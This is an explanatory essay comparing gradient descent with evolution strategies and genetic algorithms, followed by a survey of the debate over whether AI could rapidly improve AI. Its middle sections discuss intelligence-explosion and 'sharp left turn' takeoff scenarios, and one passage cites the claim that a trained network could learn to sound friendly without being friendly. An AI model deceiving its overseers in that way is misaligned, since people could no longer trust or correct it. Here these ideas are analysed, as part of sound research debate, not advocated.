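# Gradient descent and blind variation at the scale of billions of parameters

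## The question and the terms needed to follow it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training a network means changing those numbers until the function does its job well. Engineers train nearly all large networks, including the language models behind chatbots, by gradient descent, which calculates how each number should change before changing it. Another approach, inspired by biological evolution, changes the numbers at random, tests the results, and keeps the versions that score well. Gradient descent now trains networks with billions of adjustable numbers, while methods that rely on random changes have mostly stalled at far smaller sizes. Researchers disagree about why this gap exists, how much of it remains, and whether it is relevant to how fast AI could improve AI.

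### Parameters, loss and gradient

The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, or weights, and d is the number of them. Together with an input, such as an image or the start of a sentence, they determine the output. All d parameters can be treated as the coordinates of a single point, written θ, in a space of d dimensions. Training moves θ through that space in steps.

The walk needs a measure of how well the network performs. When training examples come with right answers, the usual measure is the loss, which is how far the network's output is from the right answer, averaged over the examples. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) calls this average the empirical risk. A lower loss is better. When there is only an outcome, such as the final score of a game, people use a reward, and higher is better. Changing the sign of a loss makes it a reward, and vice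 versa.

The gradient is a list of d slopes, one per parameter. Each slope gives the rate at which the loss rises when that parameter alone goes up a little. Going against the gradient is the direction in which the loss falls fastest, at least nearby, and gradient descent consists of many small steps that way:

θ′ = θ − η g

Here g is the gradient at θ, θ′ is the new setting, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For networks, backpropagation computes all d slopes in one backward pass.

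With a large dataset, averaging the gradient over every example before each step takes too much computation. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) therefore estimates the gradient from one example or a small random batch. The estimate is noisy but, in the standard version, unbiased, meaning it equals the full gradient on average (*Stochastic Gradient Descent with Biased but Consistent Gradient Estimators*, 2018). *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, traces the method to Robbins and Monro's 1951 work and adds that several communities have since "invented" it again under other names.

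### A slope or only a score

*A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2025) defines zeroth-order methods as those that use only the value of the loss or reward at the points they try. They are called zeroth-order because they use no derivatives, not even the first derivative, which is the gradient.

Scores do contain information about slopes, if one is willing to pay for it. Measure the loss, nudge the parameters a short distance, measure again, and divide the change in loss by the distance. Liu, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the standard recipe. Pick a random direction u and a small distance μ, compute

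[f(θ + μu) − f(θ)] / μ

where f is the loss, and multiply the result by u to get a crude stand-in for the gradient. The quotient approximates the slope along u. It is one number about one direction, and it leaves the slopes in all the directions at right angles to u unknown. A gradient contains enough to work out the slope along every direction at once.

### One step in two parameters

Take about the smallest model that can learn anything. It has one input x, two parameters w and b, and the output w × x + b. There are two training examples: input 1 should give 3, and input 2 should give 5. (The perfect setting is w = 2, b = 1.)

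Both parameters start at 0, so the model outputs 0 each time and misses by 3 and 5. With squared errors, the loss is (9 + 25) / 2 = 17. Calculus gives the slopes of the loss as −13 for w and −8 for b. Both are negative, so both parameters should go up, w more than b. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step about 1.5 long leads to w = 1.3 and b = 0.8, where the loss is 1.7.

Now suppose someone can measure the loss but not its slopes. They try five random changes from the same starting point, each again about 1.5 long. These changes are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

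| Try | Change in w | Change in b | Loss afterwards | Score relative to the other tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.9 | −1.2 | 15.1 | +0.63 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0 | 42.1 | −1.00 |
| 3 | −0.9 | +1.2 | 19.3 | +0.38 |
| 4 | +0.5 | +1.4 | 4.0 | +1.31 |
| 5 | −1.2 | −0.9 | 47.5 | −1.32 |

The simplest policy is to keep try 4 and drop the rest. This lowers the loss from 17 to 4.0, compared with 1.7 for the gradient step. Random search does better here than it would with more parameters, because in two dimensions a random direction has a decent chance of being roughly right. The gap between 4.0 and 1.7 is therefore not typical of larger problems.

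Keeping only the best try also discards evidence. Tries 2 and 5 both lowered w and did terribly, which is good evidence for raising w.

The last column of the table is used to recover it. Each entry is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which that try came out better (plus) or worse (minus) than the average of the five. Multiplying each change by its z-score and averaging the results gives +0.79 for w and +0.54 for b, which is within three degrees of the direction of the true downhill step. The two worst tries, with their signs flipped, now contribute more than three quarters of the average for w. A move of length 1.5 in this direction brings the loss to 1.8, better than any of the five tries and close to what the gradient achieved. Another five draws could easily have done worse, but the calculation is the same at any size.

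### Evolution strategies and genetic algorithms

That weighted average is the core of an evolution strategy (ES). The procedure is short:

1. Start from one parent, a setting θ of all d parameters.
2. Draw N random perturbations ε₁ to ε_N. Each is a list of d numbers from a bell curve centred on zero.
3. Form N offspring, θ + σεᵢ, where σ sets how far from the parent they lie.
4. Run every offspring on the task and record its reward Rᵢ.
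5. Move the parent by the reward-weighted average of the perturbations, discard the offspring, and go back to the second step.

As a formula, in the form that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used at OpenAI:

θ′ = θ + α × (1 / Nσ) × Σᵢ Rᵢ εᵢ

Here α is the step size and Σᵢ means "add up over all N offspring". *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) simplifies this update for language models by folding the factor 1/σ into α and replacing each raw reward with its z-score Zᵢ. The update becomes θ′ = θ + (α / N) × Σᵢ Zᵢ εᵢ. The example above is this formula with N = 5, σ = 1 and α set to give a step of 1.5. Each offspring contributes a single number to the calculation, its reward, however many parameters the network has.

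Salimans and colleagues also explain that the average estimates the gradient of a blurred reward, which is the mean reward over settings scattered around θ. The blurred reward has slopes even where the original has none, as in a game that is simply won or lost. As σ shrinks, the calculation turns into the nudge-and-divide recipe, applied along random directions.

This makes ES hard to place in the usual classification. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) calls it zeroth-order because it never evaluates a derivative, while *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) counts it as gradient-based because it approximates a gradient and then follows it. The two labels are compatible because ES estimates the gradient from scores alone.

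A genetic algorithm (GA) makes no such estimate. The version in *Deep Neuroevolution* is deliberately bare:

1. Create a population of N parameter settings.
2. Score every one of them on the task.
3. Keep the best T as parents and drop the others.
4. Produce N − 1 offspring, each time picking a parent at random and adding bell-curve noise to its parameters.
5. Add an unchanged copy of the best individual (a precaution known as elitism), and return to scoring.

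Many GAs also use crossover, which combines parameters from several parents in one offspring. Such and colleagues left it out for simplicity.

Both procedures add random noise to the parameters and score the results, but they use the scores differently. A GA improves only if some mutant is actually better, and that mutant then survives whole, with its useless changes as well as its lucky ones. ES keeps none of the offspring. It uses both good and bad samples to estimate which way to move the parameters, and the new parent is a setting that has not yet been tested. An argument about the odds of a lucky mutant therefore applies to a GA but may not apply to ES.

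The name "evolution strategy" (ES) has been used for both kinds of method. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues point out in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) that the original evolution strategy, which Ingo Rechenberg described in 1965, compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better. By the distinction above, it was a method that kept winners. In current work on large networks, "ES" nearly always means the averaging kind.

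### What makes variation blind

The phrase "blind variation" comes from discussions of biological evolution, and the psychologist Donald Campbell applied it to human creativity in 1960. In *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, the philosopher Kronfeldner (2009) distinguishes three meanings of "blind".

Biologists call variation blind, or undirected, when the chance that a change occurs does not depend on whether it would help. The changes need not be equally likely. Some regions of a genome mutate more often than others, and ultraviolet light raises mutation rates, but in neither case is a mutation more likely because it would be useful. Equal likelihood is a stronger condition that people often confuse with blindness. Campbell later offered a much weaker sense, in which a trial is blind if nobody knows beforehand that it is worthwhile. Almost any guess meets that definition,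 including an expert's well-informed one.

Kronfeldner recommends the biologists' sense, which is also the useful one for training methods. The mutations of a GA are blind because the noise is drawn without reference to the reward. A gradient step is not blind, because the loss determines its direction. In ES, the perturbations are blind and the parent's move is directed. A gradient step can overshoot and make the loss worse, so the weaker sense would count it as a blind guess too and obscure these distinctions.

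### Inner loop and outer loop

The two-parameter example assumed a learning rate of 0.1, and a larger rate can overshoot. A rate of 0.2 would have brought the loss to 2.3, and a rate of 0.3 would have brought it to 19.0, higher than where it started. The slopes of −13 and −8 are the same in all three cases, so they don't determine which rate to use. A practitioner would typically run all three and keep the best.

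An inner loop adjusts the weights, and an outer loop around it chooses everything the inner loop takes as given: the learning rate, the architecture (how the parts of the network connect), the training data, the objective and the training rule. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, an essay on artificial general intelligence, describes trying many settings of a learning algorithm as an outer loop around an inner algorithm that people designed. The same system can use gradient descent in its inner loop and trial and error in its outer loop.

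People often describe biology in the same terms, with evolution as the outer process and learning within a lifetime as the inner one. They disagree about whether the parallel holds for AI. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes the parallel and argues against it.

### Three questions

The first question is why gradient descent scales. Going downhill is easy to picture with two parameters, but it isn't obvious that the same procedure should keep working with billions. The explanation could be the amount of computation a gradient takes, the number of directions a search without gradients has to cover, or the shape of the loss across parameter space. Each of these explanations needs its own evidence.

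Second, does blind variation stall? Qiu and colleagues set out to challenge what they describe as a long-standing assumption that searching directly over the parameters of a very large model would be infeasible. Testing this fairly requires specifying the method, since an ES and a GA use their samples so differently. It also requires separating pretraining, which builds a network's abilities from random weights, from fine-tuning, which adjusts a network that already works.

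The third question is whether any of this shows how fast AI could improve AI. It arose in debates over an "intelligence explosion", which GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) describes as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued that a "complexity brake" on understanding the brain would slow such progress. Cannon (2011) replied in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that nobody needs to understand a brain to match it.

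If brains evolved slowly because mutation is blind, a machine that improves by following slopes might improve much faster. But gradient descent operates in the inner loop, and much of AI research consists of choices in the outer loop.

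## The case that gradient descent frees AI from evolution's slowness

The argument that gradient descent makes fast AI progress possible is a reply to an older argument that progress would be slow. In October 2011, Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published a magazine article disputing the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a "singularity" by 2045, a point at which machines would surpass all human abilities.

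### The complexity brake

Kurzweil's forecast extrapolated from decades of exponential gains in computing. *The Singularity Isn't Near* (Allen and Greaves, 2011) objected that the forecast also depends on far more capable software, and that nobody could write it without first gaining a deep scientific understanding of human cognition.

They expected that understanding to get harder to extend as it grew, because each advance requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They called this effect the complexity brake. Their main example was the brain. A computer repeats identical transistors billions of times, whereas evolution and experience have shaped each brain circuit separately, so researchers find more variation the more closely they look. The economist Arnold Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, saw the same pattern in cancer research and macroeconomics.

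AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) sets out Allen and Greaves's argument premise by premise. Allen and Greaves considered three ways to get the software: understand the brain, copy it, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought copying would also require understanding, because a scan doesn't reveal how the scanned parts behave. They expected the complexity brake to slow AI research too, so building from scratch wouldn't avoid the problem. AI Impacts found the support thin. The claims are all qualitative, and we can't work out from slow progress and a long way to go whether it will take until 2045 or well beyond.

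### Two replies from 2011

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) defended both his trend lines and his view of the brain. He argued that computing progresses predictably even though no single project does, just as a gas obeys predictable laws although each of its particles moves at random. Particular technologies do reach their limits, but when vacuum tubes stopped shrinking, researchers were already looking for a replacement.

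The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints Kurzweil's more specific argument about the brain. He concluded that the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns, because its design has to fit in the genome. By his count, the genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information for about 100 trillion connections, which is at least a million connections per byte. If every circuit were unique, the design would fill hundreds of trillions of bytes. Learning adds a great deal more information, as he acknowledged, but AI systems can learn as well.

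This is a good reply to the claim that every circuit has its own design, but weaker evidence that the work would be quick, because a compact design can still be hard to decipher. The blog's author also warned Kurzweil against confusing the cerebellum, which has billions of repeated patterns, with the more complex cerebrum.

Kurzweil still accepted that researchers would need to understand how types of neurons work and how the brain's modules connect, though he thought there was less to understand than Allen did. Cannon argued that they wouldn't need this understanding at all, because brain scanners were improving exponentially and a sufficiently detailed model of a brain would think whether or not anyone knew how. Allen had said that such a scan would have to capture the brain's activity over time as well as its structure. Cannon agreed, but saw no reason why scanners would fail to do so.

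That part of the reply is a forecast about scanners and could be wrong, but the principle behind it doesn't depend on scanners. Any procedure that improves a system by checking how it behaves could in principle also produce something its makers don't understand.

### The argument in premises

The fuller version of the case replaces the scanner with an optimiser, a process that repeatedly changes a system in ways that improve its results. No single author makes the case in the form below. Most of the parts come from Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, and from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the risks of advanced AI.

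1. Optimisation can build working systems that nobody understands.
2. Evolution did so when it produced human brains, and it was slow.
3. Gradient descent does so much faster, because each step uses the slope of the loss for every parameter.
4. Speed at fitting a network's weights becomes speed at improving AI.

If the four premises are true, neither our ignorance of how minds work nor the pace of evolution limits how fast AI can improve. The conclusion about ignorance doesn't depend on gradient descent, because if evolution built brains without understanding them, understanding isn't strictly necessary. The conclusion about pace needs all four premises. Even if both conclusions hold, progress might still be slow, because there may be other limits.

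### Building without understanding

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) draws on 70 years of AI research. Chess researchers spent years putting human knowledge of the game into their programs, but in 1997 a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion. The same happened 20 years later in Go, where programs also learned by self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built around knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In each case the built-in knowledge helped at first and then held progress back, while search and learning kept improving as computation got cheaper.

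Sutton agrees with Allen about the complexity of minds, calling their contents "tremendously, irredeemably complex", but he draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that since nobody can write all that complexity down, people should build only general methods that can find it.

Sutton's examples support the first premise well, but they don't favour gradient descent over evolution, and he mentions neither. He credits cheap computation, and a blind search that kept improving with more computation would fit his lesson equally well. On his account, people also still have to devise the general methods. The modern vision networks he cites, for example, still have convolution built in (applying the same small filter across the whole image).

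### How slow natural selection is

Yudkowsky's *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007) puts numbers on evolution's slowness using standard formulas from population genetics. Suppose a mutation gives its bearers a fraction s more offspring than other members of the population. If it spreads at all, the average time it takes to reach everyone in a population of size N is

generations = 2 ln(N) / s

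where ln is the natural logarithm. A 3% advantage is large for a mutation. In a population of 100,000, it takes 768 generations to spread, and in a population of 500,000 it takes 875. With a 1% advantage and a population of a million, the figure is 2,763.

Most helpful mutations never spread through the population, because each starts in a single individual and can easily die out by bad luck. The chance that one spreads is about twice its fitness advantage, or 6% for a 3% advantage. Yudkowsky estimates that in a population of a million, a particular mutation might recur only once every hundred generations. At that rate, a copy that succeeds would take about 1,700 generations on average to appear, and another 900 or so to spread.

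Adaptations with several parts take longer still. If mutation B gives a 5% advantage only to organisms that already have mutation A, and 1% of the population has A, then B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. In practice, B is unlikely to spread until A is common, and a third mutation that depends on B is unlikely to spread until B is common too.

These formulas describe one mutation at a time, and calculating how much a whole genome can gain in a generation is a separate problem. But they show why selection needs so many generations to build anything complicated.

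The faster optimiser in the 2007 essay is a human programmer, who can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Yudkowsky credits programmers with foresight, abstract thinking, the ability to learn from a single test, and the ability to change several connected parts together. Gradient descent clearly shares only the last of these. It changes all the parameters at once, but it follows the slope at their current values and does not plan ahead. The essay therefore supports the claim that evolution is slow, but the claim that gradient descent is fast needs separate evidence.

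### What the slopes add

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that natural selection could add only a handful of bits of information per generation to our ancestors' genes, and that everything it added had to fit in a genome of about 750 megabytes. Gradient descent, by contrast, calculates a slope for each of billions or trillions of parameters from every batch of text. They conclude that a thousand batches can teach a network far more than a thousand generations of selection can store in genes.

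Counting slopes overstates the difference somewhat, because a billion slopes calculated from the same limited batch of text are not a billion independent facts.

Yudkowsky and Soares used this contrast mainly to argue that a different optimiser is likely to produce different minds. They did not use it to argue that AI will improve quickly. A small genome favours simple solutions, and they suggest that real friendliness was a simple way for early humans to seem like good friends. Gradient descent can store a huge number of conversational patterns in a network, so the network could learn to sound friendly without being friendly.

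They also used the contrast to explain why language models of 2024 seemed shallow to them. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released that year, has 126 layers, each with about four sequential operations, so it can take roughly 500 sequential steps for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. Their "wild guess" was that such a model is mostly an enormous collection of fairly shallow patterns. By August 2025 they thought newer models were less shallow, and noted that models which write out their reasoning can take many more steps in sequence. If the guess was right, though, gradient descent's advantage in the amount learned did not bring an equal advantage in depth.

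That they could only guess at how the model works is itself an illustration of the first premise.

The two authors also describe important similarities. They write that natural selection and gradient descent both "blindly adjust inner parameters" until the outward behaviour is right. Only mutation is blind in the biologists' sense, but both processes are blind in that neither involves any understanding of what the parts do.

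In a footnote, they say that natural selection can sometimes find deeper and more powerful tricks than gradient descent, because it tries out whole alternative ways for genes to build an organism. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a fixed skeleton that people designed.

### From faster training to faster progress

The case depends mostly on the inference from fast training to fast progress. Gradient descent can train a network quickly, but a better network next year may depend on different choices in the outer loop. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also objects to comparing AI training with human evolution, in which whatever a generation of animals learns dies with it.

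Suppose, for example, that each experiment in AI research takes ten days, three to train a network and seven to devise the experiment and interpret the result. If training became instantaneous, each experiment would still take seven days, and research would go only about 1.4 times as fast. A larger speedup would require shortening the other seven days too.

They could shrink if trained networks did the devising and interpreting. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) makes a similar argument, though it doesn't depend on gradient descent. Evolution steadily improved hominid brains with a very inefficient method. An AI that is good at computer science could apply a better method to itself, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next. Yudkowsky calls this "folding in" the curve, because the AI being improved now does the improving.

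A system that starts at level 1 and gains 0.1 each round from a steady outside effort reaches level 6 after 50 rounds. If the system does the work itself, and each round adds a tenth of its current level, it reaches about 117. This result depends heavily on improvements not getting harder to find. If ability grows only with the logarithm of the effort put in, having the system improve itself makes little difference, an outcome Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle".

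Yudkowsky expects better returns, and his main evidence is the human lineage. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as one might expect if each gain had been much harder than the last. He calls this summary "incredibly oversimplified". He also notes that observers only exist where intelligence did evolve, which could make it look easier to evolve than it is. And he says the difficulty for evolution almost certainly differs from that for engineers or for AI.

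He illustrates the stakes with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, but warns against treating it as an analogy. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones. Physicists call this number k, and the reaction grows whenever k is above 1. Because a few neutrons were delayed, the reaction doubled only every two minutes. With the same k and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Faster training would shorten the delay between one generation of AI and the next. Whether each generation contributes enough to the next to sustain growth depends on k, which training speed alone does not determine.

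So the case depends on several empirical claims:

- A full gradient is cheap enough that the information in it is worth the cost.
- Search without gradients falls far behind as the number of parameters grows.
- Small downhill steps lead to good networks, and seldom get stuck at poor ones.
- Gradient methods can make the choices in the outer loop, or the AI systems they train can.
- Improvements to AI do not become harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them.

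## The case that gradients stop at the weights and design remains trial and error

Some people doubt that the success of gradient descent carries over to AI improving AI. They accept that it trains networks quickly, but the next AI system will also depend on choices in the outer loop, where researchers mostly have to try a design and see how well it does.

### What natural selection corresponds to

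In a LessWrong post, *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, CuriousApe11 (2023) asked why people so often compare the two when they work on different things. Natural selection shaped the brain's architecture, its initial wiring and the rules by which it learns. Gradient descent is a learning rule that people chose, so its biological counterpart is whatever adjusts a brain's connections during one lifetime. The counterpart of natural selection in machine learning is the search for better architectures, data and training methods.

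| Process | Loop | What changes | What guides the changes | Time for one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Outer | Genes, and through them the brain's layout and learning rules | Differences in survival and reproduction | A generation |
| Lifetime learning | Inner | Connections in one brain | Prediction errors and rewards | A fraction of a second |
| Weight training | Inner | A network's parameters | The gradient | One batch of data |
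| AI design | Outer | Architecture, data, objective and training rule | Researchers' reasoning and the results of experiments | Up to a whole training run |

If this mapping is right, contrasting fast gradient descent with slow natural selection means comparing an inner loop with an outer loop. Brains also learn quickly within a lifetime. The speed of AI progress would depend heavily on the process in the last row of the table, where gradients are scarce.

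Gradients for design choices are scarce partly because many of these choices can't be varied continuously. A researcher can slightly change a learning rate, but can't move a tiny distance from one architecture to a completely different one. Even where small changes make sense, the relevant measure is the network's performance at the end of training. A lab could estimate the gradient by changing each setting slightly and dividing the change in performance by the change in the setting, but for twenty settings this would take 21 complete training runs, one as a baseline and one for each setting. Researchers have found ways to differentiate through training for some choices, but not for most.

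### Engineers in evolution's place

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argued for a similar mapping in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He matches the human genome with the code for training an AI, lifetime learning with the training itself, and an adult's thinking with the trained network. The only counterpart to natural selection in his scheme is the engineers who wrote the code.

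Byrnes was disputing a forecast that an automated search will discover the learning algorithm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with a human's breadth of ability. On this view, the search will find the algorithm much as natural selection found the brain's, and the programmers will have little idea how it works. He thinks the precedents suggest that people will design it instead. Engineers who wanted to build flying machines studied wings and aerodynamics rather than running an evolutionary search over bodies. People also invented the well-known learning algorithms.

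He explains the pattern by arguing that automated search suits algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated for anyone to write. An image classifier is ideal because it can run thousands of times a second and has to capture a great many details, such as the shapes and colours of trucks. A learning algorithm is nearly the opposite, since a single run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks but the principles behind it are fairly simple.

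The length of each run matters most if the search must wait for a run to end before changing anything. Byrnes guesses that an early AGI would need at least weeks or months, and perhaps more than a year, to build up common sense from nothing. At that pace, he says, the outer loop would receive only dozens of bits of information.

If a training run takes three months and shows only whether a new design is better or worse than the old one, ten years of consecutive runs would supply 40 bits. That is enough to choose ten settings with 16 options each in an existing design, but far too few bits to specify a new learning algorithm from scratch, because even a ten-kilobyte program contains about 80,000.

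Byrnes adds that an algorithm found this way would probably run slowly. Neural networks mostly multiply matrices. If the algorithm needed to sort a list, the search would have to build a sorting procedure out of matrix multiplications, which would be far less efficient than ordinary sorting code. Engineers who knew it needed to sort could write that code themselves.

Byrnes does not conclude from this that AI progress must be slow. He expects programmers to inspect each result, form hypotheses and run small tests, and he thinks they can find the missing principles. He found OpenAI's language model GPT-3 encouraging because it had learned a good deal of common sense from a simple learning algorithm with a very simple objective.

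Training could in principle produce a network that knows a great deal and can also keep extending its knowledge indefinitely on its own after training. Byrnes doubted this, because the more a network already knows, the less it gains from learning during a task, but he said this was probably the weakest step in that part of his argument.

### A jump with a specific cause

Pope also separates evolution from lifetime learning, but draws a different conclusion. He argues against the "sharp left turn", the prediction that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable and that the methods keeping them safe will fail at the same time. People often support this prediction by pointing out how abruptly human technology took off after a very long period of biological evolution.

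Pope explains that takeoff with rough arithmetic. If a brain makes two learning updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, during which natural selection makes one. Most animals lose nearly everything they learn when they die, but human culture preserves some of what people learn. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, he calculates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

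The takeoff therefore came from ending an enormous waste. He argues that AI developers have no comparable waste to end, because they concentrate their computing power in a single large run instead of splitting it among millions of tiny networks and throwing away what each one learned. Each leading model also uses far more computation than the one before, so reusing all of the older model's computation would save relatively little.

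Pope concludes that forecasts of AI's pace shouldn't rely on evolution at all. That removes one reason to expect a sudden leap, but it also means sceptics can't argue that AI design will be slow because evolution, the other outer loop, was slow. Pope still thinks progress could be fast if AI systems start doing much of AI research or seek out new training data themselves. He expects either to cause a less abrupt change than culture did.

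Byrnes and Pope accept much of the mapping, but neither infers from it that AI will improve slowly. That conclusion also requires assuming that something in the outer loop will stay slow no matter how capable the AI doing the research becomes.

### Chollet's bottlenecks

François Chollet, who created the deep learning software Keras, offered such a premise in his November 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which quotes much of the essay.

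Chollet argued that every self-improving system is part of a larger system, whose other parts become bottlenecks when one part improves. He held that most of our problem-solving ability lies outside our heads, in books, computers and other shared tools, and that "our brains themselves were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process." Science already builds on its own results, yet he judged that physics advanced no more between 1950 and 2000 than in the previous half-century. In an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he called self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but said that it typically runs into a bottleneck instead of exploding.

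A bottleneck can still leave room for a large speedup. In the earlier example, a research project spends three days training a network and seven days devising the experiment and interpreting the result. An AI that did the seven days of thinking instantly would make the research 3.3 times as fast. Any further speedup would have to come from quicker or smaller experiments.

Yudkowsky thought researchers would find such experiments. He guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had ordinary computers, progress might speed up fiftyfold, because they would choose experiments that needed less computing power. If only the computers became a thousand times faster, he guessed the speedup would be fivefold at most. Neither guess was based on data. Still, he and Chollet could agree that bottlenecks exist and disagree enormously about the outcome, because a fiftyfold speedup would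 compress four years of research into about a month.

He also offered two historical counterexamples. The world economy has kept growing exponentially because people found ways around whatever was running short, and in 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything humans had learned about the game. But AlphaGo Zero could learn from a huge number of games because the rules of Go determine who won, and applying them takes almost no computation. To find out whether a new architecture is better, researchers have to train a network with it. AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence about how fast a system can improve when feedback takes little computation, but much weaker evidence about AI design.

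Chollet's appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem was less persuasive. According to the theorem, no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. MIRI pointed out in reply that the real world isn't an average of all possible worlds. If every sequence of coin flips were equally likely, we couldn't predict the next flip from a thousand heads in a row, but with a real coin we should expect another head. A method that exploits such regularities can do well on a very broad range of real problems.

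### What the experiments cost

The strength of Chollet's objection depends on how much experimentation AI design needs, and companies' spending gives some indication. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, looked at three AI companies. They estimated how much of each company's research and development spending on computing went to the final training runs of released models:

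| Company | R&D spending on computing | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

OpenAI thus spent more than nine dollars on other R&D computing for every dollar it spent on final training runs. That other spending paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the company never released. A sceptic can reasonably see much of it as the cost of searching for designs without a gradient to guide the search.

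Nobody outside the companies knows how the remainder divides among those uses, though, so we can't assume that all of it is trial and error. The OpenAI figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI, the research group behind it, relied on press reports of documents shown to investors, which included projections for the last quarter of 2024, and had to assume that OpenAI was spreading its research costs over two years.

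Pope doubted that OpenAI used as much computation in tuning GPT-4 as in the final run. The 2024 spending figures cover different models and more kinds of work, but they suggest that development can cost several times as much as the final run. His larger argument still holds, because a company that could recover everything it spent outside its final runs would gain roughly a factor of ten, compared with the factor of billions in his account of human evolution.

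Denain and Wu also considered whether followers can avoid some of the cost. A company behind the leaders can learn which ideas worked and skip many of the failures, so final runs should take a larger share of its budget. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. The evidence from MiniMax is weak, because its share for final runs falls to about 12% when its Hailuo product line is excluded.

Experiments need data as well as computing power. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that a shortage of data could hold back AI systems that build their own successors, even if those systems have plenty of ideas and chips.

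### Where the mapping strains

The comparison between AI design and evolution is weakest where it treats the designers as a source of random changes. In a later essay, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes (2025) distinguished two ways of judging an idea. We can collect new evidence, or we can ask whether the idea makes sense and agrees with what we already know, which he calls discernment. Natural selection has only the first, whereas most research uses both, and mathematicians working with pen and paper can get a long way with discernment alone.

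AI design is therefore not blind in the biologists' sense, because researchers are more likely to propose a change if they have reason to think it will help. This could save many trials. If one random change in a thousand improves a system, a blind search needs a thousand trials on average to find an improvement, while a researcher whose ideas work one time in ten needs only ten. Each trial may still be expensive, and the researcher has to run it to find out whether the idea works.

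Byrnes used this point against Pope, who had suggested that an AI could speed up science by gathering and analysing new data very quickly. Byrnes replied that someone has to decide which data are worth gathering and what they mean. Some scientists have made far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement. An AI with better judgement could likewise make faster progress without running more experiments.

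Charlie Steiner replied to CuriousApe11 that an AI that redesigned its own architecture might be doing something like deliberate engineering, and that neither evolution nor human learning is a good analogy for that.

AI researchers also learn from their failures. A lab can use its code, its data and the results of failed runs to plan the next experiment, whereas in natural selection a harmful mutation disappears with the organisms that carry it, leaving no record of why it failed.

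Trials also don't all have to be full-sized runs. Pope quotes OpenAI's report that it could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. If a small run uses a thousandth of the computation, the computing power for 40 full runs is enough for 40,000 small ones. How much that helps depends on whether a design that does better at small scale also does better at large scale. When it doesn't, the lab has to do the full-sized run to learn how well the design works.

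## The case that evolution and gradient descent are closer than they look

The arguments so far all contrast gradient descent with natural selection, but some biologists and physicists think this contrast is exaggerated. They accept that mutation is blind, but point out that selection acts on a whole population. Under fairly ordinary conditions, the population's average moves up a slope in fitness, much as the parent does in an evolution strategy.

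### The slope a population climbs

In 1979 the biologist Russell Lande published an equation for how a population's average traits change in one generation:

Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄

Here z̄ is the list of average traits, such as height and beak length, and Δz̄ is the change in that list. W̄ is mean fitness, the average number of offspring. The gradient ∇ ln W̄ lists how fast the logarithm of mean fitness would rise with a small increase in each average. G is the genetic covariance matrix, a table of how much heritable variation each trait has and how strongly the traits vary together.

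The equation follows from three steps:

1. Individuals contribute to the next generation in proportion to their fitness. Selection therefore shifts the average by the fitness-weighted mean of everyone's deviations from it.
2. Suppose the traits follow a bell curve, and an individual's fitness depends only on its own traits. Moving the centre of the curve up a little puts more weight on individuals above the centre and less on those below, in proportion to their distance from it. The slope of mean fitness is thus the same weighted mean, rescaled by the variation in the traits.
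3. Offspring inherit only the genetic part of their parents' deviations, so G takes the place of the total variation.

The weighted mean in the first step is almost the ES update. Averaging over many blind deviations in the population recovers the slope, even though no individual has any information about it.

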